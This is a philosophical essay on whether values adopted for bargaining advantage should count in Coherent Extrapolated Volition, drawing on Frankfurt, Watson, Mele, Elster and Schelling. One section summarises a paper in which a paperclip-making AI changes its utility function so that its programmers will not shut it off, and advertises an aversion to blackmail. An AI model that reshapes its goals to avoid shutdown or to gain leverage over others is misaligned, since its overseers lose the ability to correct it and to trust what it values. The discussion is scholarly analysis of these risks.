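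Ana needs no promise either. In a parliament where the other delegates can predict what hers will do, a delegate who would refuse 60 hectares gets better offers. She therefore refuses 60, although she wants land as much as ever and knows that 60 is better than nothing. These accounts give different results when the strategy fails and also after it has succeeded:

| | If the final offer is 60 hectares or nothing | After her strategy has won her more land |
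|---|---|---|
| Parfit | She refuses, irrationally, unless something restores her reason | She has no further reason to be irrational |
| Gauthier in 1994 | She accepts, so she couldn't rationally have resolved to refuse | She never used the strategy |
| MacIntosh | She refuses because she now prefers no deal | She keeps the preference for similar bargains and otherwise wants land |
| Updateless reasoning | She refuses, though she would like the 60 hectares | She has the same values as before and may bulldoze the shrines |

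An updateless reasoner who expects a pliable opponent would hold out for 99 hectares rather than 70, but the chance of meeting someone like herself restrains her. Suppose people choose only between accepting any share and being "resolvers", who refuse any share under 70. A resolver gets 70 hectares from an accommodating opponent, who keeps 30, and nothing from another resolver. If a proportion *q* of opponents are resolvers, she expects 70(1 − *q*) hectares, compared with 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q* for an accommodating person. So the policy gets her more land only if fewer than 40% of opponents follow it.

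The answer also depends on what she imagines knowing when she chooses her policy. If she knows that she will face an accommodating Ben, refusing is a good policy. If she doesn't know whom she will face, refusing is risky. If she doesn't know whether she will be Ana or Ben, refusing is pointless, because whatever one gains the other loses. Updateless reasoning doesn't determine which of these starting points is correct. Whoever designs the extrapolation would have to choose one, and that choice could determine how stubborn everyone's extrapolated self would be.

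### An AI that changes what it wants

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies similar reasoning to an advanced AI. The AI's utility function is the rule it uses to score outcomes, so changing the function changes the AI's goals. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would normally avoid such a change, since a future version whose goal was to make thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. But if other agents can see its utility function and treat it differently as a result, changing the function may lead to more paperclips.

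Blackmail is one of their examples. A group that threatens to destroy many paperclips could force the AI to do almost anything. If the AI gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail, and makes that dislike visible to everyone, potential blackmailers will probably leave it alone. A dislike of yielding could also help in ordinary bargaining, as Ana's threshold does, but it carries the same danger if both sides have one. The researchers acknowledge that blackmail is hard to define. Insisting on $80 of a $100 split between two agents seems close to it, but insisting on $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95.

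Miller and colleagues think an AI will usually change its utility function only if it expects a better result by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of the new function. An AI that dominates everyone else would have no need to change. The AI running CEV is in that position, but the people it represents depend on one another's agreement, and the AI sees all their values. The extrapolated Ana therefore meets the last two conditions, and whether she can expect a better result by her old utility function depends on what Ben does.

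The same incentive could protect Ben. If he came to hate giving anything extra to people who had acquired their values for advantage, Ana would gain nothing from her conversion and might never attempt it. But he would need to distinguish Ana from Cara, or he would refuse Cara as well.

In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip-making AI changes its utility function to include human welfare because its programmers would otherwise turn it off. The change is real, so the AI still cares about human welfare after it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes. It even searches its own code for any hidden mechanism its former self might have planted to reverse the change. To the settled convert, extrapolation could be such a mechanism. If she foresees that a certain course of reflection would return her to wanting only land, she has the same reason to avoid it that the AI has to search its code.

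The paper relies on stories and simple games, with no experiments on actual systems. An AI's goals might also be easier to edit than a person's. But the argument requires only that an agent can change its values and that others can see them, and CEV would put people in that position.

### Yudkowsky's three-stage check

Yudkowsky noticed that strategy could distort extrapolation in a different part of CEV. He worried that most people might turn out to be selfish even after idealization. They might, for example, vote for a world where it was legal to own artificial people as slaves. To guard against this without letting the AI's builders dictate the future, he suggested a check with three stages:

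1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth. It then works out a separate CEV for the people who contributed to the project, which can only approve or reject the first result. If it approves, the AI goes ahead.
2. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV approves or rejects this fallback too.
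3. If it rejects the fallback, the AI shuts down safely, and people think again or follow a plan agreed beforehand.

In the first stage, the AI has to extrapolate people as though nobody would check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, Yudkowsky tells the AI to "delete that concern and extrapolate them as though they didn't have it". Otherwise the check would have what he calls a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory. People who foresaw a veto would ask only for what the contributors would accept. The contributors would then shape the whole future without rejecting anything, though Yudkowsky wants them to have only a yes-or-no vote.

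Contributors might also act strategically, rejecting an acceptable result because they hoped to get a better one from the fallback. Yudkowsky wants to know only whether they would find the result too horrible to allow, so the AI removes their thoughts about the alternatives. It also removes people's thoughts about the coming check when it works out the fallback.

These instructions concern the contributors' check. To cover the bargain between Ana and Ben, a designer would have to extend them so that the AI also deleted any concern about how holding a value or refusing an offer would affect a person's own share. Neither Ana nor Ben would then acquire a threshold during extrapolation in order to get more land. If both started out wanting only land, they would get 50 hectares each and avoid the 49% chance of a breakdown.

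The extended instruction would still miss a value that had become fixed before extrapolation began. The settled convert reveres graves and shrines, and by then she may have no thoughts about the bargain for the AI to delete. The other parts of the check wouldn't stop her either. The fallback might exclude Cederborg's fanatics, but Ana may wish Ben well on his 15 hectares, and the contributors are unlikely to find an 85–15 split too horrible to allow.

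Removing strategy from the extrapolation could even increase the reward for adopting a value beforehand. Ordinarily, Ana has to worry that Ben's extrapolated self will respond with a threshold of his own. If the AI prevents that response, her 85 hectares are safe. Ana and Ben would then compete in the years before the AI runs, when both can still go to festivals.

### Removing a worry and keeping the person

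Yudkowsky doesn't explain what it would take to delete a concern. The extrapolated Ana is supposed to know everything the AI knows, including that there will be a bargain. Removing that knowledge would conflict with the aim of fully informing her. The AI could instead let her keep the knowledge but stop it from affecting what she wants. That seems possible for a single, separate thought, such as "If I revered the valley, I would get 85 hectares."

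Many thoughts about other people's reactions are not purely strategic. When Ana asks herself what Ben would refuse, she may be looking for the lowest offer he would take or wondering what she could fairly ask of him. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Someone who reasons this way constantly imagines other people's objections. If the AI deleted all of Ana's thoughts about what others would accept, it would remove part of her conscience and might make her greedier.

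A designer could tell the AI to delete only the self-interested version of the thought, but people's minds don't keep self-interest separate from other motives, just as Carlsmith observed about values and beliefs. A woman who has negotiated for a union for thirty years, for example, is firm with employers because firmness works, because her members trust her, and because she is proud of it. She will probably be as firm as ever if the AI removes only her calculations, but her family might not recognize her if it removes the firmness itself.

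Making Ana a worse strategist may also require her permission. CEV reduces Fred's hatred because Fred wishes to be free of it, but Ana has expressed no wish to be worse at strategy. She might agree if the AI did the same to Ben. If both want only land and would otherwise randomize, each can expect 25.5 hectares as a strategist and 50 without strategy, so both have reason to accept losing strategy in advance. Someone who expected to be the only strategist would have no such reason.

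That seems a good enough justification for a narrow deletion, in which the AI works out what a person would want if wanting it didn't affect her share. The AI doesn't have to treat the answer as a description of her whole character. A broader deletion of every trait that strategy had helped to form would need a different justification. It would probably change Cara too, since she also learned from the people around her when to stand firm.

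### What strategy does for each Ana

The bluffer has the most to gain from becoming a better reasoner. The AI sees through her lie, but her extrapolated self could replace it with a real commitment. Under Nash's rule, she could acquire the threshold and get 85 hectares if Ben did nothing. In a parliament, she could adopt a policy of refusing. The narrow deletion would prevent both and leave her with 50 hectares.

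In a parliament, the resolver keeps her resolution, and probably raises her demand, if she reasons updatelessly or accepts Gauthier's 1984 argument. If Kavka, Parfit or the later Gauthier is right, she gives it up when she sees that carrying it out would only hurt her. Under Nash's rule, the AI gives her 50 hectares simply because she wants land, so the question hardly arises. Deleting her strategic thoughts would also leave her with 50 hectares in the parliament, unless she had come to take pride in keeping her resolutions.

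The convert would like to lose her reverence, but as a good strategist she would wait until the AI had divided the valley, so she gets 85 hectares. Deleting her strategic reasoning leaves the reverence in place but removes her only reason to be glad of it. She would then have no reason to wait, and her share would depend on whether the AI acted on her wish to lose the reverence.

The settled convert and Cara each get 85 hectares with or without the deletion, as long as Ben hasn't acquired a threshold of his own. Neither needs strategic reasoning to keep caring about the valley, although the settled convert needed it to start caring.

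## Whether endorsing a value makes it one's own

The convert would keep her reverence even with better knowledge and reasoning, but she hopes to lose it one day, which seems a reason not to count it as hers. Many philosophers think a person's attitude toward a desire makes it her own, rather than something that merely happens in her. They call this relation identification. The best-known account of it, by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives more support than one might expect for counting the reverence as hers.

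### Addicts and a curious physician

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about first-order ones. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict's craving is just as strong, but he is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

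Frankfurt also imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to know how their craving feels. He wants to crave the drug but not to take it. Watson (1975) explains in *Free Agency* that such a man has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Ana resembles the willing addict in that she wants her reverence to be her will, and it is. She wants reverence for its side effects, as the physician wants the craving for what it would teach him, but a reverence she would never act on would not help her in the bargain. If she felt awe at the shrines and would still sign for 10 hectares, she would have no threshold, and Nash's rule would give her 50. To get 85, she must be someone who really would refuse a small share. Frankfurt counts a desire as a person's will if it moves her or would move her, so Ana's reverence qualifies even though the AI never offers her a small share.

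The convert's hope of losing her reverence by spring doesn't change that, since wanting a desire to move you is different from wanting to have it. She wants her reverence to move her for as long as she has it. Frankfurt did worry about people whose second-order desires conflict. Levine, in *Freedom of the Will or Freedom from the Will?*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict would leave a person "a helpless bystander to the forces that move him". The convert's two wishes can both be satisfied because they concern different times.

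The resolver wants land, and she wants that desire not to move her when someone offers her 60 hectares. Her desire for land is roughly like the unwilling addict's desire for the drug. Her case is odder, though, because the addict also has a first-order desire to stay off the drug, while she doesn't care about the valley in any way that would make refusing attractive.

### Wanting a desire for what it brings

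The convert passes Frankfurt's test because Frankfurt doesn't ask why a person wants a desire to move her to act. He says her reasons need not be moral. An obvious fix is to require that her endorsement not rest on advantage.

David Lewis's theory of value shows why some such requirement is needed. In his 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*, he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defined valuing a thing as desiring to desire it. This definition fits the unwilling addict, who desires the drug without valuing it.

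The theory that people value whatever they desire to desire works badly for Ana on the day she thinks of converting. She wants to revere the valley only because reverence would bring her 35 hectares, and she hasn't yet been to a festival, but the theory implies that she already values the valley. By the same reasoning, a man whom a demon will torture unless he desires a saucer of mud values the mud as soon as he hears the threat. The theory could avoid these results by counting a second-order desire only if the person has it for its own sake.

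The convert would then fail. The settled convert also gets the 35 hectares and may enjoy them, but she would pass because she would want to go on revering the valley without them.

Taken literally, though, the requirement is too strict. The settled convert wants to keep her reverence partly as a means of protecting the shrines, since without it she might let somebody bulldoze them. A father may want to go on loving his son because he would neglect the boy if he stopped, and nobody would call his love strategic. So the requirement has to allow reasons that concern the thing a person values and exclude only unrelated rewards, which are reasons of the wrong kind. The convert can also give the reason about the shrines, but without the extra land it wouldn't be enough to make her want to keep her reverence.

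If Cara has never asked herself whether she wants to revere the valley, she has no second-order desire about it, and Frankfurt would have to call her a wanton in this respect. Lewis's appeal to dispositions helps, because she would presumably say yes if she considered the question. But Lewis also asks who "we" are in his definition. If "we" means everyone, the valley's sacredness is a value only if Ben would come to value it too, and then Cara's reverence might not count any more than Ana's. CEV starts with each person's own volition, so it needs an answer for each person separately.

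### Desires all the way up

Watson objects to Frankfurt's view that second-order volitions make a desire one's own. He argues that these volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire.

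The objection is especially hard to answer in Ana's case because her endorsement comes from her original desire for land. She wanted land, so she wanted reverence, and so she wanted reverence to govern her. Her endorsement is the same desire for land at a higher level, so it doesn't count as independent approval of the new value.

Frankfurt expected the regress and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question. Watson called this arbitrary, since it only forbids the regress to continue. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt replaced it with a comparison to arithmetic. It isn't arbitrary for someone who has checked a sum to stop because she is confident that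 she would get the same answer every time. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts end the regress, but doesn't think they explain what makes someone a person.

Ending the regress this way doesn't rule out endorsing a value for the advantage it brings. Whenever the convert checks whether it is good to keep her reverence until the AI divides the valley, she finds that it brings her 35 hectares, and she can be as confident of that as of any result in arithmetic.

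The convert fares worse under Frankfurt's later ideal of wholeheartedness, which requires that a person be undivided about what she cares about and have no wish to change it. The convert has such a wish, even if she has postponed acting on it. The settled convert does not, and she may be more wholehearted than Cara would be if Cara sometimes wondered why her grandmother's graves should matter more than Ben's crops.

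Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's early articles treat the relation between first- and second-order desires as a criterion of freedom, while his later work examines wholeheartedness as something desirable in itself, an ideal of psychic health. That ideal gives Ana a good reason to want to be at peace with her reverence, but it doesn't give Ben any reason to accept 15 hectares.

### When the endorsement hardens

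A rule that counts only values people would endorse without the advantage also creates a new incentive. Under such a rule, the convert would get 50 hectares and the settled convert 85, so the convert would gain 35 hectares by learning to endorse her reverence for its own sake. She can't do this just by deciding to, but she could try the methods she used before, such as moving in with people who think a reverent life is the best kind and rehearsing their arguments for it.

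Ana might come to endorse her reverence by preparing a case for it. Debaters tend to believe more of a case after preparing it, and hers would be about how she herself should live. But the experiments on debaters didn't measure what they wanted to want, so this is a guess about a similar process. Ana might also come to endorse her reverence without trying to, because after ten years that may be easier than being at odds with it.

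If designers then required people to endorse their endorsements, they would be rewarding that higher-level attitude, and Ana would have a reason to acquire it as well. She might fail to meet the requirement at some level, because people rarely have detailed opinions about their third-order desires, but Cara would probably fail at the same level.

### What a person judges good

Watson's own account distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, rather than sorting desires into levels. He thinks that valuing a thing involves judging it good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in what they want, so they don't give it even a small value that better reasons outweigh. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward "in a cool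 and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life.

On this view, people usually judge that something is worth doing and then want that judgment to guide them. Ana instead wanted a desire to guide her, and later looked for reasons in its favor.

Ana may well have found a value of her own. If she thinks, in a cool moment, that the graves deserve protection whatever happens to the land deal, protecting them is among her values. If she merely feels awe at the shrines, and thinks on reflection that refusing 60 hectares would be silly, she has only a desire. Watson adds in a footnote that an appetite someone cultivates because of her values may persist independently of them, which is "rather like jumping from an airplane". Ana can choose the festivals in order to get the land, and feel awe as a result, without that awe ever becoming part of what she judges good.

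Her hope of losing her reverence is evidence about which of these she has. Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One regards his desires as the devil's work and thinks he is giving up nothing of worth. The other thinks sex has some value but that he will live better without it, so he accepts a loss. If the convert imagines herself next spring without her reverence and expects only relief, she resembles the first man. If she also expects to miss something, she has probably begun to value the valley in Watson's sense.

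Watson also describes cases in which a desire leads someone to think a thing worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. The convert's reverence could be a very long case of this kind, in which the convert praises the valley for a year but just wants land before and after. Watson says such cases make it hard to identify a person's values, and he sets no limit on how long they can last.

Watson's distinction can count against Cara too. He describes a man who was taught that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although he sees no justification for staying in his own marriage. Watson does not count this aversion as valuing, since it rests on upbringing alone. If Cara couldn't say in a cool moment why the graves should matter, her reverence might be of the same kind, while the settled convert, who has had to explain herself for years, could answer at length.

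*Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a paper on Frankfurt's theory, gives a further reason to doubt that endorsement is what matters. People identify with their beliefs as well as their desires, but wanting to have a belief hardly makes it one's own. If Ana wanted to believe that her ancestors were buried in the valley, that wish would not make the belief any more hers. The paper also notes that Frankfurt himself denied that the idea of a desire of one's own could explain what valuing is. By his account, then, a procedure that tested only whether Ana identified with her reverence would leave open whether she valued the valley.

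### Fred's hatred and Ana's reverence

In Yudkowsky's example, CEV's clause "were more the people we wished we were" removes Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. These beings are a local myth, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops believing in them. With less hatred, Fred would repudiate the plan to kill Steve and be horrified at his earlier self, so his extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve.

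Yudkowsky compares this horror to Fred's disappointment over the diamond. He suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would see regret after a change of character much as people now see regret after learning which box was empty.

The convert also wants to be free of her reverence, so the AI could try the same procedure on her. With her reverence reduced, she just wants land. She is delighted that her earlier self held out for 70 hectares, because the result was 85. She lacks the regret that disqualified Fred's plan. Fred disapproves of his hatred and of what it would lead him to do, whereas the convert approves of what her reverence brings and only wants to lose it afterward.

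If the AI made her the person she wishes to be before dividing the valley, she would get 50 hectares, but she could complain that it had granted her wish too early. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the AI should respect the delay in a wish to become a better person next year, and in most cases it would be strange to respect it. Someone who prays to be made chaste, but not yet, seems to have the sort of wish that extrapolation should grant early. But the convert thinks that losing her reverence would make her more comfortable, not better. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were, and relief from an inconvenient feeling fits poorly under "humane".

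Ana might have a real ideal that does apply, such as wishing she were the kind of person who wouldn't change her own values to get the better of a neighbor. An AI that extrapolated this wish might find that she would be ashamed of the 35 hectares. She could then stop treating a small share as worse than no deal, while still visiting the shrines. The extrapolation would have the same effect on the settled convert if she shared this ideal, but not on an Ana who lacked it.

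Another clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets a person say which of her desires the AI should use. Yudkowsky treats "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" as a separate question because the AI must ask it before asking what Fred's volition wants. Fred would presumably leave out his hatred. Ana would include her reverence, because she would lose 35 hectares by leaving it out. A version of her who had never converted would give the same answer, since that version wants land and knows how much the reverence would gain her.

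The question works better if the AI stops Ana's interest in her share from influencing her answer, along the lines of Yudkowsky's instructions for the contributors' check:

| Should the AI count my reverence? | Considering her share | Leaving her share aside |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | Yes | No |
| Settled convert | Yes | Yes |
| Cara | Yes | Yes |

The AI would then drop the convert's reverence and keep the other two. But these answers come from people who still have the value. With her reverence removed, the settled convert would just want land and, leaving her share aside, would see no point in including a reverence she didn't feel. Cara might say the same if the AI removed hers. Each answer agrees with the values of the person who gives it, so Yudkowsky's requirement that the procedure be consistent under reflection doesn't settle which version of a person to ask. If the AI asks the person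 as it finds her, a value she acquired before then can determine whether it is kept.

### After the deal is signed

Suppose Ana now owns the valley, or 85 hectares of it, and can edit her own mind. The convert planned to drop her reverence at this point, and the bargain no longer stops her.

Ana's reverence gives her a reason to protect the shrines from her edited self. A craving would not create this obstacle to her plan to drop the value, because a smoker can want a cigarette today without caring whether he will want one next year. To get 85 hectares, Ana had to become someone who would rather have nothing than sign away 40 of the valley's 100 hectares. It would be odd if such a person gave up the shrines for the few extra fields they stand on. The more firmly her value supports her demand, the less likely she is to carry out that plan.

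Ana might be able to satisfy both wishes by putting the shrines into a trust that nobody could dissolve and then editing herself. The graves would lose only one worshipper. This wouldn't satisfy her if she thought the land's owner ought to honor the shrines, not merely leave them standing. If she instead cared only about refusing small shares in bargains, she wouldn't need the trust, because that value would give her no reason to object to its own removal.

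So the convert's hope of losing her reverence doesn't reliably predict whether she would give it up if she could. Some converts would press the button right away, but others would put it off every year, and an observer would find it hard to say how they differed from the settled convert.

### Ahab's thanks

The convert who hesitates over the button is divided, and an AI acting for her has to decide which side of her to follow. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) discusses people who behave as if two selves took turns being in control. It begins with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them to stop.

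Schelling at first thought this case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterward. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would give them when he was no longer about to be burned. If he learned that his other leg had to be burned too, he might want to take his thanks back, in case someone treated them as permission. Schelling also noticed that he was not a neutral judge of whether people should get out of bed in the morning, because he wrote only when he was awake.

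The same doubt applies to using predictable regret as a guide. Ana, the convert, will thank the AI if it removes her reverence, but she will also thank it if it leaves her reverence alone and spares the shrines. Her gratitude is weak evidence for either choice, because the choice determines which values she judges it by. Fred's horror at his murderous self would be equally weak evidence on its own, but his case is stronger because he already condemned hatred while he was still full of it.

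Schelling mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that the self that plans ahead could be treated as the authentic one. Typically one self plans to restrain the other, for example by keeping no liquor in the house, while the other thinks only of the present episode. Ana's planning self is the one who wants land. She arranged the festivals and the date on which she hopes to stop. If the AI sided with her, it would honor the whole plan, including her instruction to count the reverence until the deal was done. Elster's proposal works for drinkers, whose sober selves plan against a temptation, but it would reward Ana for scheming.

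Before the deal, Ana isn't divided in Schelling's sense. He distinguishes conflicts from ordinary changes of mood, in which a person sensibly provides now for what she will want later. Someone looking forward to a late film asks for a hotel room with a television, while someone trying to break the habit may pay extra for a room without one. The land-loving and reverent sides of Ana both want 85 hectares, so each is happy to provide for the other until the time comes to edit, when they conflict.

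Schelling concludes that searching for an authentic self may be a mistake when the conflict within a person is real. He considers a patient who pleads every night to die and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. Both selves can be authentic, and the question is then how to deal fairly between them, much as with two people. For Ana, the AI could compromise by giving equal weight to the 85 hectares she gets with her reverence and the 50 she gets without it. She would then have 67.5 hectares, so she would still gain 17.5 by converting.

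It also leaves out Ben's interests. Schelling points out that other people have a stake in which of a person's selves prevails, as he did when he wanted the people near him not to smoke. Ben would much rather deal with the Ana who just wants land, even if the reverent Ana were more authentic by every test philosophers have proposed. Whether Ana's value is her own is a separate question from whether Ben should give up land for it, but CEV as Yudkowsky describes it would answer both by consulting Ana.

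### What each of them can claim as her own

Neither the bluffer nor the resolver has any reverence to endorse, so both still get 50 hectares under Nash's rule.

The convert's case depends on details that Yudkowsky left open. She gets 85 hectares if the AI simply asks whether she wants her reverence counted. She gets 50 if the question leaves out her share, or if the AI grants her wish to be free of the reverence before the date she had in mind. The two grounds for giving her 50 are the strongest that idealization offers for removing a strategically adopted value, and they no longer apply once she approves of the value for its own sake.

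The settled convert has reached that point, because she wants her reverence to motivate her, would want it even if it brought her no extra land, and judges the valley worth protecting. She keeps her 85 hectares unless she has an ideal of fairness that makes her ashamed of them. Cara also gets 85 hectares, but her claim is slightly less secure because she may never have asked herself whether she wants the value her grandmother gave her.

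## Whether a value's origin should count against it

Anyone who still thinks the settled convert should get less land than Cara has to object to how the convert acquired her reverence. They might argue that a value with such an origin isn't really her own, or that Ben shouldn't have to give up land for it even if it is.

Either objection can succeed where the other fails. If kidnappers addict a man to heroin and he hates the craving, the craving isn't his own in Frankfurt's sense, but he has a strong claim to treatment at public expense. A collector's passion for rare stamps may be entirely his own, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give him stamps.

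### Implanted values and arranged ones

In philosophy, "autonomy" means self-government, or acting on motives that are one's own. Some philosophers think it depends partly on a person's past. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) explains their reasoning with two psychological twins who have exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Most people want to say that only the first is autonomous, and since the twins' present minds are identical, the difference has to be in their histories.

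John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in 1991, which Mele quotes and then criticizes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

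Ana, the convert, passes easily. She organized the process herself, paid attention to it from her first festival, and reasoned correctly about the extra hectares. The ban on self-deception might exclude her if she had lied to herself about the graves or about what she was doing, but not if she knew the truth about both when she went to the festivals.

Cara's case is harder because, as a small child, she couldn't reflect on what her grandmother was teaching her, so the test has to depend on what she would have done if she could. If her grandmother dragged her to the shrines and slapped her for fidgeting, she might well have resisted, even though people sometimes love what they learned by methods they hated.

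Christman later replaced this test with one based on whether a person would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on it in light of its history. Weimer objects that the person's reaction would depend on her present mind, so the twins would react the same way. The settled convert, who knows about the land deal and is at peace with it, would pass for much the same reason she passes Frankfurt's tests.

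Mele objects that Christman's original test covers only how a desire developed. He imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can experience addiction directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't stop. Alice developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Mele therefore adds the condition that, at any given time, a person must either be able to shed the desire or not rationally judge it best to shed it.

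The convert meets this condition when it matters, because she judges it best to keep her reverence until the AI has divided the valley. If she tries and fails to drop it the following spring, she will be in Alice's position, but she will already have her 85 hectares.

Weimer thinks Mele's condition is too weak. In his own example, an addict named Beth could quit if she decided to, but her addiction stops her from ever properly considering it. He would also require people to be able and disposed to reconsider a value when important new evidence turns up. Suppose that the night before Martin Luther defended his views at the Diet of Worms, someone had shown him good evidence that a rebellious translator had invented the biblical passages they were based on. If Luther couldn't take this in, we might doubt that he still governed his convictions. The same would be true of Ana or Cara if she couldn't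 take in the news that the graves belonged to another family. But this requirement concerns how people hold their values now, so Ana can satisfy it whatever her original motive was.

Another pair of Mele's characters shows why deliberate conversion is so hard to exclude. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) recounts their stories. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but wasn't wholehearted about it. He freely set out to become wholehearted, succeeded, and years later murdered a man. Sally was one of the gentlest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erased her values while she slept and implanted Chuck's. The next day she killed a neighbor. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing but Sally isn't responsible for hers.

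Ana acquired her reverence the way Chuck acquired his cruelty, by working on herself, though her value is far more innocent. Weimer reports that, in Mele's later theory, a person doesn't authentically possess a value if it came from a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mind and left her practically unable to shed it. Mele adds that the bypassing doesn't matter if she arranged it herself. So even if Ana had hired a hypnotist to instill her reverence, the bypassing would not make it inauthentic.

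The theory would exclude Ana's reverence if her cousin, hoping to inherit the land, had sent the hypnotist without telling her. Reverence produced this way is worth excluding, because a bargain that rewards people for having demanding values gives relatives and governments a reason to instill such values in others. Frankfurt wouldn't exclude her reverence even then, since he denies that the origin of a person's motives affects how autonomous she is. He and Mele disagree about Sally, but neither has grounds for denying that the settled convert's reverence is hers.

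### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster studied desires that adapt to what people expect to get, which seem closer to Ana's. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) calls this adaptive preference formation and asks why such preferences should guide social choices. The fox's indifference is a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him, since he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he wouldn't get any.

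Unlike the fox, who wants less because he expects to get nothing, Ana wants more because she expects the AI to favor people who are hard to satisfy. Elster's complaint still seems to apply. The AI would justify giving her 85 hectares by her reverence, but she acquired that reverence because she expected the AI to respond to it with 85 hectares.

But Elster doesn't object to everyone who adjusts her desires to her circumstances. He approves of conscious "character planning", in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her aims to fit them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for the difference between this and sour grapes, and finds three suggestions in Elster's text:

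- Adaptation is a purely causal process, while a character planner engineers the change. Colburn replies that character planning is a causal process too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. So are hunger and the desire for sleep, Colburn points out, and it would be strange to think that these threaten autonomy.
- Drives cause adaptation, while second-order preferences guide planning. But Colburn describes a wife, from an example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whose wish to have only obedient desires leads her to suppress her dislike of washing the dishes without noticing. A second-order preference has changed her, and she seems less autonomous as a result.

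Ana meets all three criteria for a character planner. She engineered the change, did so consciously, and was guided by a desire about which desires to have.

Colburn thinks a preference lacks autonomy if its explanation is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of it. The convert knows why she has her preference, so its explanation is not covert. Colburn even allows that someone might openly decide to use covert means, for instance by asking an expert to change her preferences without her noticing.

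Strangely, this could make the reverence of an Ana who planned everything more autonomous than that of a bluffer who talked herself into real reverence over years of arguing. The bluffer may not know why she feels it. If she couldn't keep feeling it once she knew, her reverence would have a covert explanation, while Ana's would not. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. If he is right, the covert origin of the bluffer's reverence doesn't count against it either.

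In *Sour grapes and character planning*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (1992) distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that a character planner ends up with coherent preferences and the fox does not. The fox has changed his mind about these particular grapes but not about what makes grapes good. Ana's preferences would be similarly incoherent if she revered the graves in this valley but would willingly build a car park over identical graves elsewhere, and could give no reason for the difference. She can fix this by thinking harder about why graves matter, so Bovens's test would reject her conversion only if it was hasty.

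### Whether Ana manipulated herself

Someone might reply that Ana's earlier self manipulated her. The Ana who just wanted land chose the festivals and the company she kept, and the reverent Ana didn't exist yet to object. Schelling's union officials stirred up their members to get a better wage, and Ana did the same to her future self.

This reply works only if the earlier Ana is a different agent, since Mele exempts whatever a person arranges for herself. Suppose she is. Then the reverent Ana got her values from somebody else, but so did Cara. Suppose also that Cara's grandmother had the same motive as the earlier Ana, and taught Cara to honor the graves because a family with a reverent granddaughter would get more land. If the songs and visits were the same ones an honest grandmother would have provided, it is hard to believe that this motive makes Cara's reverence any less her own.

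Sally's case troubles us mainly because of how her values changed. She had no chance to use her judgment, and the psychologists destroyed the values that would have resisted the new ones. Ana's ten years of festivals, which she was free to leave, are more like an upbringing, and gentler than many. If Ana had instead paid a hypnotist to erase her old values overnight, her case would be much closer to Sally's, at least for people who doubt that her earlier consent covers the person she became.

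Mikhail Valdman goes further and thinks origins don't matter at all. In his view, a desire is autonomous if the person has deliberated and decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. The settled convert has done this, but Cara may never have. *Autonomy and History* argues that both approaches ask too much, because people have many autonomous desires that lack the right origins and that they never decided to keep. That seems right about Cara, but relaxing the standards to accommodate her makes it no easier to exclude Ana.

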